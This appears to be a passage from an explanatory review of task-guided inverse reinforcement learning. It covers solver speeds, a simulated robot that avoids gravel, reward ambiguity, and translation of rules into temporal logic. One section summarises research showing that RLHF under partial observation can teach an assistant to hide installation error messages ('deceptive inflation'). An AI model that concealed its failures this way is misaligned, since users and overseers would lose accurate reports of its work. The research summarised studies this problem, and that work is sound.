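SARSOP is the better choice for small problems. It solved Rocks more than 200 times faster than SCPForward and earned slightly more reward. SCPForward has the advantage on larger problems, particularly when moves have uncertain results. Giving moves in Intercept a 10% chance of slipping increased SCPForward's time by 28%. SARSOP's time rose far more, by 516% according to the paper's text or 492% when calculated from the times in its table.

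The supplement to the 2022 paper overstates how much slower SARSOP is than SCPForward. It reports a gap of at least two orders of magnitude on large problems, when SARSOP succeeds at all, but of the problems SARSOP solved, only Evade shows a gap that wide. SARSOP took 14 times as long on Avoid with slipping and six times as long on Intercept with slipping, and it was faster on Avoid without slipping. The times also measure somewhat different things, because SARSOP runs until it has shown that its policy is close to the best possible, while SCPForward stops when it can find no further improvement nearby.

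SCPForward produced a policy on the two largest problems, while SARSOP did not. It used the full hour on Evade, which has 36,361 states, so that policy is the best it had found by the cut-off. Both of its policies were memoryless, and adding ten memory states would make the problem about ten times larger.

These times also cover only one solution of the forward problem, which IRL has to solve many times. Later solutions should be quicker, but a problem that takes an hour the first time is still a poor candidate for learning from demonstrations. The solver can handle tens of thousands of states, but the practical limit for learning is probably lower.

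### The robot and the gravel

For the robot study, Djeumou and colleagues returned to the Army's interest in terrain. They used Unity, software for building 3D games and simulations, and collected ten demonstrations from a human. Their model of the environment had 3,350 states. The learner could see only four grid cells in any direction, and its sensors identified terrain correctly 90% of the time.

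The unreliable sensors stand in for the shifting terrain labels that had caused problems in the Army project's first year. If errors are independent, the majority of three readings is right 97% of the time, and a learner with memory could use this.

In the standard POMDP, an observation depends only on the current state, so a second look at the same ground has an independent chance of being right. But a real camera that mistakes wet gravel for road will probably make the same mistake again. The model can represent such errors only if its states include their causes, such as wetness, and each added cause makes the problem larger.

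The rule was ¬gravel **U** goal, meaning "no gravel until goal". Djeumou and colleagues report that the learner satisfied the task and behaved similarly to the human driver. They also give a figure of 294% for the comparison between learning with and without the rule, but the claim as worded contradicts the sentence before it, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how much the rule helped.

Under the standard definition of "until", which the researchers had adopted in 2022, the rule requires the robot to reach the goal, but they say it does not. Their description fits a different operator, "weak until", which also holds if the robot avoids gravel forever and never reaches the goal.

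The difference affects what the experiment demonstrates. With a weak "until", a parked robot satisfies the rule, so the robot must have learned from the demonstrations to drive to the goal. If the team used the standard "until", the rule itself required the robot to reach the goal as well as avoid gravel, and less of its success is due to the demonstrations.

The choice of gravel also makes this a limited test of Lennon's proposal for the project, which was to use rules for dangerous ground and demonstrations for preferences. Gravel is ordinary terrain, and disliking it is the kind of preference that demonstrations were supposed to teach. A more demanding test would apply the rule only to real hazards and measure how well the robot had learned the driver's preferences among the other surfaces.

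The robot study is the most realistic evidence for the method. It used demonstrations from a person rather than a computed policy, and its model had about 240 times as many states as the Maze has cells.

### The need for a known model

These results all assume that the learner already has a correct model of how actions turn out and what the sensors report. An error in the model can distort both the inferred reward and the safety estimate.

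Small errors in the model can cause a policy to miss its required probability of success. Suppose a route has ten steps beside gravel, and the model gives each a 1% chance of slipping onto it. The calculated probability of staying off the gravel is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, which just meets a threshold of 90%. If the true chance of slipping is 2%, the probability is only about 82%. SCPForward's verification step would not detect this, because it checks the policy against the same model. In the experiments, the researchers avoided the problem by running their policies in simulated worlds whose properties they knew or could set.

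Djeumou and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their method assumes a known model, and they left a version without that assumption to future work. The extended paper kept the assumption. GAIL learns from trial runs, so its training does not need explicit probabilities, but the researchers still needed the model to compute the beliefs its policy uses to act under partial information.

Work on related problems relaxes parts of the assumption. In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues learn the automaton for a task from the agent's own experience in an environment with unknown dynamics. Their method could help where nobody can write the rule or supply the transition probabilities, but it does not infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations under partial observation.

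Another approach is to copy an expert without inferring a reward. Warrington (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, considers a trainee that sees only images and copies an expert with fuller information. This takes fewer interactions with the environment than learning directly from rewards, but it can fail if the expert uses information that the trainee lacks. The Maze learners without a rule also had this problem. Removing the known model would not solve it, and would make it harder to check a rule in advance, because the probability of satisfying the rule would have to be estimated from trial runs. For a rule about minefields, those trials would have to take place in a simulator, and someone would again have to establish how accurate the simulator is.

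## Whether the inferred reward is what people intend: the debate up to 2026

Even with an accurate model of the world, a learner may infer a different reward from the one its demonstrator had in mind. The argument for using rules as well as demonstrations is that people can state some requirements, such as keeping out of a minefield, but can only show others, such as how long a detour they would take for a smoother road. A learner that accepts only one kind of evidence loses the information in the other. The 2017 grid experiment supports this argument because its recordings revealed so little about the task.

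Topcu made a broader version of this argument in his own name in the abstract of a 2022 keynote, *Autonomous systems in the intersection of formal methods, learning, and controls*. He wrote that building "physics-based, contextual, or structural prior knowledge" into learning algorithms improves data efficiency by several orders of magnitude and helps systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. Topcu (2025) repeated the claim almost word for word in *Autonomous systems in the intersection of control, learning, and formal methods*. His 2022 examples were neural networks with built-in physics and jointly learning a task's structure and a policy, so the data-efficiency figure does not describe task-guided IRL.

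How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitation, where a reward that misrepresents what the demonstrator wants does no harm if it helps the learner copy the behavior, from attempts to find out what someone wants, where the reward has to be correct. The 2022 method is built for imitation, so it can tolerate wrong weights, but only in the environment where the learner's feature totals match the expert's.

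### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Take a maze in which a run ends at the exit or in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.9. Person A gets 10 points for reaching the exit and cares about nothing else. Person B is indifferent to the exit but loses 1 point for every step and 10 for ending in a bad state. If a run lasts T steps, B's discounted step costs come to 10(1 − 0.9ᵀ). The totals are:

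| How the run goes | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the exit after T steps | 10 × 0.9ᵀ | 10 × 0.9ᵀ − 10 |
| Ends in a bad state after T steps | 0 | −10 |
| Never ends | 0 | −10 |

B's total is always 10 less than A's, so A and B rank all policies identically. They will produce the same demonstrations whether they act perfectly or with the randomness that causal-entropy models allow, so recording more demonstrations will not tell them apart. Restricting the reward to a few features chosen by hand does not help either, because both rewards use only the three features of the Maze experiment.

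If we add a side door that ends the run but is neither the exit nor a bad state, A ignores it, while B leaves by whichever way out is nearer. A robot that learned B's reward from A's demonstrations would therefore behave perfectly before the door was added, but could leave by the wrong door afterward.

According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem in the 2000 paper that introduced IRL. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable under the three most common assumptions about demonstrators: that they act optimally, that they maximise causal entropy, or that they are "Boltzmann-rational", choosing better actions with exponentially higher probability. They also point to a partial remedy from Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity under the causal-entropy assumption. In the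 example, one demonstration in a maze with a suitably placed side door would make it much easier to tell A from B, but someone would first have to think of adding the door.

Another response is to ask how much the remaining ambiguity matters for a particular purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes this approach and illustrates it with a small simulated three-lane road, where attempts to change lanes succeed 60% of the time.

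A more direct reply is to give the robot a written rule. The rule "Eventually reach the exit" would make the robot continue past the side door, whichever reward it had inferred. If the rule determines the most important parts of the behaviour, errors in the reward do less damage. This is probably the best defence of the task-guided method, and it does not require recovering the true reward.

The rule also changes what the learner infers. The 2022 method changes a feature's weight only when the learner's total for that feature differs from the expert's. If the rule alone keeps the learner off gravel and the driver also stayed off it, both totals are zero, so the gravel weight stays at its starting value no matter how much the driver dislikes gravel. The inferred reward then describes only what the demonstrations add while the rule is in force. A robot that used this reward elsewhere without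 the rule could be indifferent to gravel.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

An IRL algorithm must also make assumptions about how people act on what they want. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications.

An error of this kind can reverse a conclusion. A hypothetical driver dislikes gravel by 2 points and chooses between road and gravel with Boltzmann probabilities. When the road is open, the driver takes gravel with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. On half the trips a fallen tree blocks the road and gravel is the only way through, so the driver takes gravel on about 56% of trips overall. A learner whose model omits the trees solves for the preference that would produce 56% and gets log(0.56/0.44), or about +0.24, a slight preference for gravel. If its model included the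 trees, it would recover −2 from the same recordings.

The learner here is right about how rational the driver is but wrong about which options the driver had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that this kind of mistake can sometimes be catastrophic. Information asymmetry makes it likely, because an expert who sees more than the learner often responds to obstacles the learner does not know about.

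Other errors concern the person's psychology. Most IRL algorithms assume that people discount the future by a constant factor and are neutral towards risk. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, which draws them disproportionately to immediate rewards, and that they are often sensitive to risk. Causal entropy allows for random departures from the best action, so it helps little with these systematic ones. Skalse and Abate report an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Skalse and Abate also derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

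Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility results about learning the behavioural model from the same recordings as the reward. Skalse and Abate summarise them as showing that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always find degenerate solutions among its candidates. A driver who likes roads and is good at finding them leaves the same tracks as one who likes gravel and is reliably wrong about where it is. Only an assumption from outside the data can rule out the second explanation.

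People who know that a robot is learning from them may also behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. It is a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach. A driver might go up to the edge of the gravel, stop and turn away, which nobody would do on an ordinary trip. This partly answers Lennon's complaint that competent drivers never show a robot bad ground. But the robot must know that the driver is teaching. Otherwise, under the ordinary assumptions of IRL, it would infer that the driver is rewarded for being at the edge of gravel.

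### Who writes the rule

The 2022 experiments tested the method only with correct rules, and the method offers no way to produce one. Someone has to write the rule, infer it from behaviour or translate it from ordinary language.

In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues inferred rules from demonstrations, and Ankit Shah and colleagues developed a Bayesian version that gives a probability for each candidate formula. More recent work infers reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as the agent passes through the stages of a task. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay recover such a machine when the learner observes neither the rewards nor the machine's internal state. "Partially observed" here means that the learner lacks the demonstrator's record of progress through the task, which differs from its meaning in the work of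 Djeumou and colleagues. The framework starts from an optimal policy, so the doubts about demonstrator models apply to it too.

The rule was meant mainly to supply information that the demonstrations leave out, so inferring it from those demonstrations undermines its purpose. Inference can still uncover the order of a task's stages, and Memarian and colleagues went further by using queries to gather new evidence.

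Translation from ordinary language does add information, since the person says something that the recordings do not contain. Its reliability varies greatly between studies. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduced a benchmark called VLTL-Bench, built from 43 logical templates, and reported "significant weaknesses" in translation systems with strong earlier results. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives the starkest figures, from a test in which the formula had to fit a particular context:

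| System | Grammatical formulas | Formulas with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, five examples | 74.6% | 12.9% |

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The gap between the columns is more informative. NeuroNL2LTL also checked automatically whether each formula was grammatical, possible to satisfy and non-trivial. Such checks can establish that a formula makes sense, but not that it expresses what someone meant. Although 86.2% of the formulas passed all three checks, only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong.

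*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is much more favourable. The researchers gave language models a few examples and no special training, and judged the accuracy "already practically significant". The models often found a correct formula within a few attempts when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span. But somebody has to recognise which attempt is correct, and the study describes an error in which the formula looked like a proper condition and response but had different truth conditions.

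The form of the rule seems to matter more than the length of the sentence. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas became larger or more deeply nested and as their automata grew, while the length of the English had a less consistent effect. Some of the failures were due to the English itself. Human checkers rewrote 29.3% of the benchmark's paraphrases, which raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a benchmark sentence so garbled that its researchers could not work out the meaning even with the reference formula. A translator cannot recover a requirement that the sentence does not express, but it can ask for clarification. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies selective conformal prediction, a statistical technique that lets a system decline to answer when its error rate would otherwise exceed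 a chosen limit.

The rules in the 2022 and 2023 experiments are easy by these standards, since each has only one or two operators. Even so, the robot study left open two readings of "no gravel until goal", and someone giving the instruction in English would probably not have thought about the difference. A translator could point it out by asking whether it would be acceptable for the robot to stay parked forever.

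The best defense of written rules is that people can inspect them. People can't tell from a list of reward weights whether a robot will stay parked, but they can test a short formula on example runs, which VLTL-Bench supplies with its formulas. They can also check a rule against the demonstrations. If the driver crosses gravel in three of ten recordings, a rule against gravel is either wrong or stricter than the driver thinks necessary. Recordings can expose a rule that forbids too much, but not one that forbids too little, because a careful driver's recordings will satisfy it.

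### When the person sees less than the machine

In Djeumou and colleagues' work, the learner sees less than the expert. The opposite arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the system learns to earn that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people making the comparisons see only part of what the system did.

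Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time, and that a success always produces a message and is worth 6 to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. On average, an assistant that reports its errors is worth 0.5, and one that hides them is worth 0.

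A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant failed or never tried. If the user assigns probability *p* to "never tried", silence seems to be worth −6(1 − *p*), and the assistant that hides errors appears to be worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*. That is more than 0.5 whenever *p* is above one sixth, so even a fairly suspicious user would train the assistant to hide its failures.

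The general result has a short proof. Let J be a policy's true value and J_obs the value it appears to have to the person judging it. The difference J_obs − J equals the average amount by which the person overestimates the behaviour minus the average amount by which the person underestimates it. Standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy is not truly the best, its J is lower than the best policy's while its J_obs is at least as high, so its difference is larger. Compared with the best policy, then, overestimation has increased, underestimation has decreased, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification" when the system gives up true value to look better, for example by cluttering its output with long logs. The result applies when the state fully determines the observations, and it does not require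 the system to intend to deceive.

The discrepancy disappears in one unrealistic case, where the person knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. A more practical remedy is to model what the person believes. Lang and colleagues found in proof-of-concept experiments that this can improve the learned behaviour, but they proved that it does not always identify what the person wants. In the installation example, raising the value of "never tried" by 1 − *p* and lowering the value of a hidden failure by *p* leaves the average value of silence unchanged, so every comparison the user makes stays the same. This ambiguity vanishes in some environments, but in others it is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad behaviour.

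The ambiguity also affects robots that learn from demonstrations under partial information. The 2022 method averages over beliefs too, and so loses the same kind of information. If road and wet gravel always look alike to the learner, it cannot distinguish two ways of driving that produce the same average, even if the driver would never confuse them. In both settings, the quality of the inference is limited by how accurately it accounts for what each party saw.

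The incentive to deceive does not carry over to a robot that imitates recordings, because no one is judging its behavior and it gains nothing by hiding a mistake. That would change if, for example, a soldier approved or corrected its driving while watching through the robot's own camera.

By analogy, written rules might help in RLHF too. The rule "Never suppress an error message" concerns what the assistant does, so a program with the complete log could check it without relying on what the user saw. But such a rule would cover only the forms of concealment somebody had thought of. It would also need labels for events the user never sees, just as the robot's rule needs a model that includes the gravel's location.

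### Topcu on changing expectations

Topcu's public statements from 2026 are about certifying autonomous systems. They do not discuss inferring intentions from demonstrations or feedback, so applying them to task-guided IRL is an inference. They are most relevant to the written rule.

In February, *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) described a project led from Texas on "dynamic certification", which reassesses a system throughout its life instead of approving it once. One strand, "specification and alignment", aims to capture the safety expectations of designers, operators and users and to reason about how these change. In March, Topcu wrote in an email quoted in The Daily Texan's *engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that evaluation should continue "as our expectations of what 'safe' means change". In an April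 profile from the University of Texas at Austin, he said that safety "must adapt to context, experience, and human needs", and that one of the field's responsibilities is to make autonomous systems "aligned with human expectations".

The idea appears in Topcu's earlier work. In *Assured Autonomy*, he presented the findings of workshops held in 2019 and 2020 with more than 100 participants. One of the group's findings was that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". Topcu also leads HAMLET, a five-year project that, according to the Center for Autonomy, will develop ways to test and verify autonomous systems that make ethical decisions.

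The 2022 method uses one formula, written before training by one unspecified author. If Topcu is right that expectations differ between people and change over time, somebody will have to revise the formula while the robot is in use. The weights would then have to be relearned from the recorded demonstrations, because they describe only what the demonstrations added to the old rule. If a new rule permitted gravel in emergencies, for example, the old weights would contain no penalty for gravel. David Fridovich-Keil, a colleague of Topcu's who spoke to The Daily Texan about dynamic certification, said that "even what is possible is still an open question".
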